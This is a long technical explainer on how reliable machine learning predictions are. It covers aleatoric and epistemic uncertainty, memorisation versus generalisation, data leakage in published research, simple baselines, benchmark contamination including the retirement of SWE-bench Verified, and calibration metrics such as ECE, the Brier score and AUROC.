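# Reliability of machine learning predictions: flagging uncertainty and telling generalisation from memorisation

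## What a reliability flag should say about a prediction

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written out by a programmer. The result is a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, which turns an input such as a photograph or the structure of a molecule into an output such as a label or a measurement. A model returns an output for every input, even when the data it learned from is irrelevant to that input. A reliability flag is any signal attached to a single prediction that shows how far to trust it, or whether the model recalled it from its data.

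During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match the known answers for a set of examples, the training data. Developers hold back other examples, the test set, and try the finished model on them. Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that correct answers on the test set suggest the model has picked up real regularities and has not merely stored its training pairs.

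A neural network is a model made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result goes to the next layer. In Freeborn's example, a picture of 28 by 28 pixels enters as 784 numbers, and the last layer gives the probability that the picture shows a cat. The numbers that the network computes between the input and the output are its activations.

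A language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. These probabilities depend on wording as well as fact, so they can't be read directly as confidence, meaning how likely a prediction is to be correct. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all answer the same question correctly, yet each starts with a different word. An image classifier's scores have a related weakness, because training rewards correct labels more than percentages that match how often those labels are correct, and the scores must add up to one across the listed classes. A classifier trained to read handwritten postcodes must therefore divide 100% among the ten digits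 even when the image shows a squashed insect.

### Two questions about one answer

Suppose a chemist has a model that predicts melting points, trained on a table of several thousand compounds. The table lists aspirin at 135 °C, and the model returns 135 °C for it. The chemist can ask whether that answer is likely to be right and where it came from. To answer the second question, she could delete aspirin's row, retrain the model and repeat the query. If the new model still returns about 135 °C, the other compounds were enough to predict it, but if it returns 90 °C, the first answer depended on aspirin's row.

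Memorisation is producing an output that depends on one particular example having been in the training data. Generalisation is getting a case right through a regularity learned from other cases, without having been trained on that case. A compound's presence in the training data does not show that the model memorised the answer, since a model can have been trained on aspirin and still base its answer on what it learned from similar compounds.

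The two questions cut across each other, which gives four cases.

| Case | In the example | Use | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled and right | Aspirin, 135 °C, from its own row | A quick look-up | Success here carries no information about the next new compound |
| Recalled and wrong | A row with a typing error, 153 °C for 135 °C | Exposes a faulty record, once someone traces it | Confidence is high, and repeating the query gives the same error |
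| Worked out and right | A compound absent from the table, a few degrees off | The purpose of having a model | Users may stretch the regularity to compounds it does not fit |
| Worked out and wrong | An absent compound with unusual crystal packing, 60 degrees off | Marks where the regularity ends and what to measure next | Looks like a good prediction unless confidence drops |

A correct answer that the model has recalled misleads most easily, because it passes the obvious check. The chemist looks up aspirin's melting point, finds 135 °C and concludes that the model is good at predicting melting points, but she has only verified the table. A confidence score would not have warned her, since high confidence was justified here, but a recall flag would have. The recall flag is less helpful with the typing error, because it would show that the answer came from a stored row but not whether the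 row was correct.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and the quarrel over them

Most of the literature divides uncertainty about whether an answer is right into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land head or tail and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but could look up only the meaning of the word. The distinction is supposed to help people decide when to collect more data, because the uncertainty is epistemic, and when to plan for errors, because it is aleatoric.

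A single probability cannot carry this distinction, so the usual recipe compares several models that all fit the data. It splits the total uncertainty about an outcome Y as

H(Y) = E[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits, and θ stands for the choice of model. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual models, which the recipe takes as aleatoric. The second measures how much the models disagree, and counts as epistemic. Take a yes-or-no question and two models. If both give 50%, the total is one bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one gives 0% and the other 100%, the average is again 50% and the total again one bit, but now all of it is epistemic.

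Researchers disagree even about that last case. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, note that its epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be if measured by how much the candidate models disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain, because only two are left. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute such conflicts to researchers using only two words, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", to describe a model's uncertainty, how far new data would reduce it, the model's accuracy and the scatter in the data.

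Whether uncertainty is "irreducible" can also depend on the model's inputs. If the chemist's model is given only a molecular formula, differences in melting point between compounds that share the formula look like random scatter. With the full structure, much of that scatter becomes predictable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding a feature can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic, so the terms only have meaning relative to a fixed setup. A physicist might object that radioactive decay is random under any setup, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates practical irreducibility, which is relative to a chosen model, from fundamental irreducibility, which belongs to the underlying theory.

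Error caused by the choice of model can also be mistaken for noise. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment on an artificial problem with known true probabilities. Networks with only one or two hidden units, the elements that make up a layer, were more uncertain than the true probabilities justified. Wider networks fixed this, but more data would not have. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, warn that standard methods overestimate the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and underestimate the epistemic part when this sort of error is present. A user would then give up on a prediction that a better model could have improved.

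*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a small example to show that more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. The inputs fall into two regions. All the training data lie in region 0, where every label is a fair coin flip. In region 1, every label equals the same hidden bit, fixed in advance. For a query in region 1, the formula above classes all the uncertainty as epistemic. A million more samples from region 0 would not reduce it, but a single observation from region 1 would remove it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. Real data sets seldom have such a clean gap, but the result weakens only gradually as region 1 enters the training data. If region 1 supplies only a tiny share of the samples, a realistic number of samples still barely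 reduces the uncertainty.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested a wide range of estimators on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found none that separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues put the rank correlation between the paired estimates in that work at 0.8 to 0.999, so the two estimates gave largely the same information. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. A design that trains the two estimates on different targets cut their correlation substantially on five benchmarks, but it needs a training signal for how ambiguous each label is, such as disagreement among human annotators, and many data sets have none.

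*Subjective Risk Decomposition* summarises the reply from defenders of the division, which is that it is valid once someone states the setup and what may change in it. That seems right, so a flag that reads "Epistemic uncertainty: high" is of little use to a user unless its maker also states what would lower the uncertainty, whether more of the same data, data from somewhere new, a fuller description of the input or a larger model. Sometimes a system can lower it by asking the user a question. In an example from Kirchhof and colleagues, someone asks a chatbot, without naming a country, when the first Harry Potter film came out. The uncertainty is reducible if the chatbot may ask which country, but irreducible if it must answer at once.

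Neither kind of uncertainty shows whether a model is recalling its training data. Ten models trained on the chemist's table may all return the mistyped 153 °C, with no disagreement and hardly any spread.

### Why memorisation is not simply a fault

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) directly tested the long-standing textbook view that memorisation is the opposite of learning. On that view, a model with more parameters than training examples could store each example separately and would then fail on new ones, unless its developers used regularisation, a family of techniques that keep a model simple. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, which left no pattern to learn. They then trained standard networks on the relabelled photographs with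 unchanged settings.

A small version of the Inception architecture, with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on both real and random labels. On the test set it scored 85.75% after training on real labels and 9.78%, which is chance, after training on random ones. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels spread over a thousand categories. Regularisation did not explain the gap between the small network's test scores. It scored 85.75% without weight decay or random cropping, two common regularisers, and adding both raised that score only to 89.05%.

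The main result compares two trainings of the same architecture, so it doesn't show a single network memorising noise and generalising at the same time. A single network did both when Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels. It fitted every corrupted label, and its test accuracy fell steadily as the share of corrupted labels rose, rather than collapsing. A model with a perfect training score can therefore be a useful predictor or a worthless one.

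Double descent, which Freeborn describes, further complicates the textbook picture. Test error falls as a network grows, rises around the size at which the network first fits all its training data, and then falls again. It is still an open question why networks that can fit anything generalise at all, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the random-label experiment as a puzzle for explanations based on simplicity.

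Zhang and colleagues had shown that networks can memorise, and in 2019 Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that they sometimes have to. In real data, a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations (species, angles, lighting), a few of them common and a long tail of them rare. In any sample, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Storing the label of such a lone example helps with every later member of its group, but gains next to nothing if the example is an outlier that never recurs. A learner cannot tell from one example which kind it has, so it has to store both to avoid missing the useful ones.

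Feldman gives an example with 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 kinds, whose frequencies fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15%. Feldman also points to differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the model. On photographs of house numbers, it reached 82.7% accuracy, against 92.8% for the same model without privacy. Private training has other side effects, so reduced memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

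Feldman and Zhang (2020) provided more direct support in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, finding that some memorised training images significantly improved accuracy on test images that looked like them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the idea to new combinations of rare features. However, the argument holds only if most labels are correct. Memorising a mislabelled example from a well-populated group does harm, because the model could already get the right answer from similar examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that the theory has been confirmed on images and text, but says it is unclear how far it applies to more typical data sets.

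A recall flag therefore doesn't mean that a prediction is wrong. If the chemist's table holds a single organotin compound, memorising it may be the model's only chance of predicting a second one correctly. But memorisation also stores typing errors, and *SoK* (2023), another survey, stresses that mislabelled samples are statistically indistinguishable from useful rare ones at training time.

### Why an average cannot answer for one case

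Developers usually report accuracy as an average over a test set. But a patient, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark, wants to know how reliable the test result is in her own case, which the average does not show. They give the example of two photographs that EfficientNet, an image classifier, misclassified as "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14% confidence and "stone wall" with 87.63%. A model can make such errors and still have a good overall score. Calibration (whether answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time) and discrimination (whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones) take confidence into account, but they too describe groups of predictions.

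Average accuracy also doesn't show how many of the correct predictions were recalled. Suppose the chemist's model comes within five degrees on 900 of 1,000 test compounds, and 500 of the 1,000 were also in the training table under other names. The model recalls all 500 of these and gets 400 of the 500 new compounds right, or 80%. Suppose also that 50 of the new compounds belong to a family with one training example, and the model gets 10 of those right. The reported accuracy is 90%, but accuracy is about 87% on new compounds from familiar families and 20% on those from the rare family.

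## Building a test that memory alone cannot pass

The chemist's 90% was misleading because half of her test compounds also appeared in the training table under other names. This can happen even to careful people, because the usual way to make a test set is to shuffle all the rows and hold back a share of them, say a fifth. Shuffling puts some copies of a compound in the training set and others in the test set.

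Suppose every compound in a table appears twice. For any row in the test set, there is about an 80% chance that its twin landed in the training data. If the model recalls every twin and gets 60% of the new compounds right, it scores

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 60% = 92%

A program that only looked up compounds in the training data would score 80%. With three copies of each compound, a test compound has at least one other copy in the training data 96% of the time, and the model's score rises to 98%, although its accuracy on new compounds stays at 60%.

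Exact copies are easy to delete once the chemist compares structures instead of names. Near-duplicates, such as two molecules that differ by one atom or two scans of the same patient, are harder because someone has to decide how much similarity to allow.

### Four ways to divide the data

| Split | Procedure | What it rules out | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shuffle the rows and hold back a share | Recall of the held-back rows themselves | Copies, close relatives and data from the future |
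| Time-based | Train on cases before a date, test on later ones | Use of information from after the date | New cases that closely resemble old ones |
| Group-based | Keep each patient, protein family or laboratory on one side | Recognition of a familiar group | Resemblance between groups, and groups that nobody recorded |
| Similarity-binned | Sort test cases by likeness to the nearest training case and score each bin separately | A good average that hides failure on unfamiliar cases | Any likeness that the chosen measure misses |

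The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on the claim being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but had images from the same patients in both the training and the test set. A group-based split, which keeps all of a patient's images in the same set, would have matched the claim. The original split would have been fair if doctors only wanted predictions about patients already on file.

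Removing closely related sequences from a test set can greatly change the result. *AI for Biologists*, a review by Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), describes a comparison of 21 language models trained on RNA sequences. After the testers removed these relatives, most of the models predicted how RNA folds no better than a bare encoding of the sequence's letters.

A time-based split suits forecasts, and studies that use language models to predict research results rely on a version of it by testing on results published after the model's training cutoff. But a recent case can still closely resemble an older one. For example, a protein structure published last month may be a slight variant of one from ten years ago.

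Similarity bins are the most informative of the four because they show where accuracy starts to fall. Runs N' Poses, a benchmark for predicted protein–ligand structures, uses them. Suppose the chemist finds 95% accuracy on compounds very similar to her training data, 70% on moderately similar ones and 30% on the rest. She can then use the accuracy of a new compound's bin as a rough flag for how reliable its prediction is. But the last bin is usually small. If it holds 20 compounds and the model gets 6 right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

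### Leakage in published research

Leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model during training, which inflates its test score. Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight kinds.

| Kind of leakage | How it happens |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on its own training data |
| Joint pre-processing | They fill gaps or rebalance classes before splitting the data |
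| Joint feature selection | They choose the input variables by looking at all the data, test set included |
| Duplicates | The same case sits on both sides of the split |
| Illegitimate features | An input gives the answer away, such as blood-pressure medication in a model that predicts high blood pressure |
| Temporal leakage | The training data include cases from after the test cases |
| Dependent samples | Training and test cases come from the same people or units |
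| Sampling bias | The test set leaves out part of the population in the claim, such as borderline cases of autism |

The last kind is leakage only in a loose sense, since a biased test set need not reveal any answers. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also produces a score that is too high for the claim it is used to support.

Researchers at Princeton University collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, in which others had found leakage in a total of 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. In one review of law papers, 156 of the 171 examined had problems.

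These totals do not give a rate for science as a whole, because the list covers only fields where someone looked for errors, and some entries concern a single paper. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the total is a vast underestimate. Many errors are in the code, which most reviewers do not read.

### The civil-war forecasts

Kapoor and Narayanan then looked closely at research on the outbreak of civil wars. Political scientists had long studied this with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Several recent papers claimed that more complex models predicted civil wars far better. Of the 124 papers in Kapoor and Narayanan's search, 12 predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the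 only four that claimed complex models performed better. All four had appeared in leading journals.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the preprint of the study, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) trace each error. Muchlinski and colleagues used a test set that was missing more than 95% of its values, including every value for 70 of its 90 variables. They filled the gaps with a program that had access to both the training data and the test outcomes (whether war had broken out), so the filled-in values contained hints about the outcomes. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, could pick out the narrow ranges into which these values fell. Logistic regression could not, because its prediction can move in only one direction as a variable increases.

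Kapoor and Narayanan showed how strong this effect is with a small simulation. They generated 2,000 artificial cases with one informative variable, deleted some of its values and filled them in by the same method. The more data they deleted, the better the model scored.

Colaresi and Mahmood reused the filled-in data set, as did Wang in a separate paper. Kaufman and colleagues made a different mistake by including inputs that nearly revealed the answer, such as other researchers' counts of the wars in progress. The table below compares the best complex model in each paper with the best logistic regression, before and after correction. The first three rows give AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of war gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing would give 0.5. The last row gives accuracy.

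| Paper | Complex, reported | Logistic, reported | Complex, corrected | Logistic, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

The complex models' advantage over logistic regression disappeared or nearly disappeared. In Wang's case it fell from 0.14 to 0.01, and the remaining 0.01 depended on a shuffled split. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained on the years before 1988 and tested on later ones, the best complex model's score dropped from 0.82 to 0.77, while the best logistic regression stayed at about 0.80. The two splits test on different wars, so the drop doesn't measure temporal leakage alone.

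The corrected numbers also have weaknesses. A test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor test however one fills the gaps, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. Small test sets are also a problem. Another of the 12 papers, by Blair and Sambanis, had no leakage, but its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. The model's reported AUROC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, which is too wide to rank it against other models.

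Nobody could have found the four errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet", where they answer 21 questions and argue that their training and test data are separate, that each input is legitimate, and that the test set matches the claim. The sheet would have exposed all four errors, but reviewers can verify the answers only if the code and data are public.

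### Comparing the model with something simpler

Kapoor and Narayanan also tested a rule that involved no learning on the Kaufman data. It predicted for each country whatever had happened there the year before. The rule was right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models beat it. The original paper had compared its models with a rule that always predicted peace, which was right only 86.1% of the time.

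The "same as last year" rule is a form of nearest-neighbour lookup, which finds the training case most like the query and returns its answer. If a complex model does no better than lookup, its score is not evidence that it does more than retrieve stored answers. The model should also be compared with the training average and a linear model. The average is the same for every query, so a model that only matches it has gained nothing from the details of the query. A linear model adds up a separate contribution from each input, so the complex model has to beat it before its score can be evidence that it has learned how inputs interact.

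Biologists have applied this check to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. Some are trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells, and their developers claimed these models could predict the effect of a genetic perturbation, meaning how the activity of all genes changes when an experimenter turns one or two of them up or down. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models.

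Their main data set covered 100 genes turned up singly and 124 pairs turned up together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and then predicted the other 62 pairs. The rival was a sum. If y₀ is the activity in untreated cells on a logarithmic scale, and y_A and y_B are the activities after perturbing gene A or gene B alone, the additive baseline predicts

y_AB = y_A + y_B − y₀

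The additive baseline uses no data from pairs, yet every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error across five random splits. The baseline cannot predict interactions, where two genes together have an effect that their separate effects do not explain, so a deeper model should do better there. But none of the models found interactions better than a baseline that always predicted no change. For most genes, three of the foundation models gave much the same prediction whichever genes the experimenters had perturbed.

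No deep-learning model consistently beat the training average or a simple linear model on single genes absent from training. To avoid handicapping the models, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the original developers to check the code, and gave two models the true values of the perturbed genes, a leak that favoured those models. However, they used only four data sets, all from cancer cell lines.

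Other groups have reached similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep-learning models (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*). The paper on the evaluation framework *Systema* reported that two kinds of averaging performed about as well as three established methods on ten data sets.

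However, the choice of metric matters greatly. Cai and colleagues point out that perturbed cells tend to differ from untreated ones in ways that have little to do with the particular gene, so a model can score well by predicting the average response. When testers calibrated their metrics against both an uninformative average and a positive control, several deep-learning models beat simple baselines. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the question open. The original claims of success still lack support, but a model may tie with the average because the metric gives little credit for predicting effects specific to the perturbed gene.

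### When the test questions are on the web

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most benchmarks are public, and language models learn from text collected across the web, so the questions can end up in the training data. This is called contamination. Restricting access to the original files does not reliably prevent it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how copies of new benchmarks quickly spread to code repositories, discussion forums and derivative data sets.

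The most direct test is to search the training text for the questions. This is possible only if the developer publishes that text, and a search for matching runs of words misses translations and paraphrases. A match shows that the model was exposed to the question, but the model might have answered correctly without that exposure.

Outsiders who cannot search a model's training text have to test its behaviour. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) combined three tests on six language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B. They sampled nine questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, for a total of 513.

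Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web as a substitute for the training text. They flagged a question if the top five results contained both the text of its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. Rates for single subjects varied widely, such as 66.7% for philosophy, but each is based on nine questions. They also estimate that contamination raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but they calculated that figure by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and by 0.4, not by comparing scores.

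In the masking test, the model saw a question with one wrong answer option hidden, was told which option was correct, and had to supply the hidden text. A model that had never met the question should rarely reproduce the exact wording of a wrong answer. In a second version, the model had to fill in one long word blanked out of the question. A question was flagged if the model recovered at least half the words of the hidden option in the first version, or the exact missing word in the second. On average, 72.5% of questions were flagged.

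That number probably greatly overestimates memorisation. Language models are good at filling in missing words from context in any text, new or old, and many wrong options can be guessed from the others, as when three are 10, 20 and 30 and the fourth is 40. Reddy M and Karmakar compare their results with random guessing, but the fair comparison is with questions written after the models were trained. The models reproduced a wrong option word for word in 14.2% of cases, which is stronger evidence of memorisation but needs the same comparison.

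DeepSeek-R1 had the highest partial match, 76.6%, but no exact matches in 1,026 attempts. Reddy M and Karmakar take this as a sign that it stored the ideas in the questions without the wording. A simpler explanation is that the model wrote long answers, which could make partial overlap likely and an exact match impossible. It also got only 29.2% of the original multiple-choice questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the scoring program may have misread its answers.

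The rewording test used 100 other MMLU questions. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each and an indirect version that described the key person or thing instead of naming it. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on the paraphrases, which it had written. The 7.0-point average drop on the indirect versions is also uncertain, because the same paper's breakdown by subject gives a drop of 11.5 points.

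A drop in accuracy after rewording may mean only that the question became harder. Someone who knows the date of the Treaty of Versailles may stumble when asked about "the agreement signed in the Hall of Mirrors", because they must first work out which treaty is meant. Paraphrasing can also introduce errors. Renumbering changes the quantities in a mathematical problem so that a memorised answer becomes wrong, but a drop may again reflect difficulty if the new numbers make the arithmetic harder. Renumbering also fails to detect a model that has memorised the solution method and can apply it to any numbers.

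Making the same changes to new questions that the model cannot have seen solves both problems. If accuracy falls by 7 points on the old benchmark and by 6 on the new questions, familiarity explains about 1 point of the 7-point drop.

Statistical detectors pool weak signals from a whole benchmark instead of judging single questions. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models, mostly in cases where the training data were known, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. In one trial, they gave each detector sets of 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark. Half the sets came from data the model had trained on and half from data held back.

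- LLM Dataset Inference checks whether the model finds the suspect texts more predictable than a set of similar texts it has never met. It got 28 of 32 verdicts right here, but elsewhere it raised false alarms when the two sets differed in style or content.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison texts. With so few documents to learn from, its imitations were poor, and it got 12 of 32 right.
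- CoDeC measures how often the model becomes less confident about a text after reading another from the same collection, which suggests that it already knew the collection. It declared everything contaminated and so got 16 of 32 right.

The best of the three therefore needs a matching set of texts that the model has certainly never met, and few auditors have one.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

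SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of new language models' programming ability. It consists of 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and it succeeds if its own fix passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, giving two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

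One was that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a function named exactly `get_annotation`, and so rejected working repairs. The audit covered only hard problems, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500, but the flawed problems it found make up at least 16% of the benchmark.

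The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each model reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a problem's identification number. OpenAI did not publish how many problems each model could reproduce, so the effect on scores is unknown.

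The two faults make each other worse. If a hidden test requires an unstated detail, a capable programmer will fail it, but a model that remembers the original fix may pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software. Among the highest-scoring models, a higher score could therefore reflect better recall.

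OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. On that benchmark's 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct repairs, and others have tests that accept incomplete ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for experienced programmers to write new benchmarks specifically to evaluate models. Keeping such a benchmark private would protect it from web scraping, but would also stop outsiders from finding faulty tests.

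## Scoring a confidence signal

To score a confidence signal, a tester needs a fair test that shows which of a model's predictions were right, and the confidence number that the model attached to each prediction before anyone checked it. The numbers are poorly calibrated if they don't match the observed accuracy, and they discriminate poorly if they are no higher for right predictions than for wrong ones.

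Suppose the chemist's model predicts the melting points of ten new compounds, and a prediction counts as right if it falls within five degrees.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A reliability diagram plots these figures, with stated confidence along the bottom and observed accuracy up the side. A perfectly calibrated signal puts every point on the diagonal. Both points here fall below it, so the model looks overconfident.

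The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps and weights each by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Here it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, adds the maximum calibration error for users who worry that an average will hide one large gap. That is 0.2 here.

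The Brier score doesn't require grouping the predictions. It is the average squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The four right predictions at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The two right predictions at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each, and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total over the ten predictions is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225, where lower is better.

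AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. Pairing each of six right predictions with each of four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right prediction has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong one is higher in 2. A tie counts as half, so AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

The risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as the chemist keeps only the more confident predictions. Coverage is the share she keeps, and risk is the error rate among those. (Conformal methods instead use "coverage" to mean the share of cases in which a predicted set contains the truth.) The error rate is 40% if she keeps all ten predictions and 20% if she keeps the five most confident. The area under this curve, AURC, averages the error rate over every possible cut-off. It is 0.27 here, compared with 0.40 for a signal that carries no information and 0.11 for one that ranks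 all six right predictions first. A perfect ranking does not reach zero, because the model still makes four errors.

We can change the confidence values without changing the predictions, first by replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4, and then by giving all ten predictions a confidence of 0.6.

| Labels | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Error rate, top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 | 20% |
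| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 | 20% |
| 0.6 for all | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 40% |

The first relabelling removes the calibration error without changing the ranking. The second also has an ECE of zero, since 60% of the predictions are right, but it is useless for deciding which ones to trust.

Real models behave much like the first relabelling. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, recalibrated the scores of VGG19, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Its ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.013, while its AUROC barely changed, from 0.921 to 0.918.

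### Why honest confidence should score best

A scoring rule sets a penalty for a stated confidence once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the chance of being right is p cannot expect a lower penalty by stating some other number. For the Brier score, the expected penalty for stating q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when q equals p. If p is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.33 for stating 0.9.

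Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. One example is the plain distance between confidence and outcome, without squaring. If p is 0.6, a forecaster who honestly reports 0.6 receives an average penalty of 0.48, while one who always reports 1 receives 0.40, so exaggerating lowers the average penalty.

Cross-entropy, another proper scoring rule, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A wrong prediction made with 0.99 confidence receives a penalty of 4.6, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. Cross-entropy therefore suits cases where a confident error does serious harm, though a few such errors can dominate the overall score.

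ECE is not a proper scoring rule. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) points out that trivial forecasts can minimise it. The constant 0.6 is one such forecast. The Brier score measures discrimination as well as calibration, so it penalises the constant, which scores 0.24. The original labels score slightly better, at 0.225. They split the predictions into a group that is 80% right and one that is 40% right, which takes 0.04 off the constant's score, and their miscalibration adds back 0.025.

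### Bins, small samples and hidden groups

Most signals take many values, so to compute an ECE, a tester has to sort the predictions into bins, such as all those between 0.8 and 0.9. The choice of bins affects the ECE. If the ten predictions are labelled 0.7 for the better group and 0.5 for the worse one, the better group is underconfident by 0.1 and the worse one overconfident by 0.1. The ECE is then 0.1 with a bin for each group, but zero with a single bin, because the average confidence and the average accuracy are both 0.6. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, apart from sampling noise, binning can only make a signal look better calibrated than it is.

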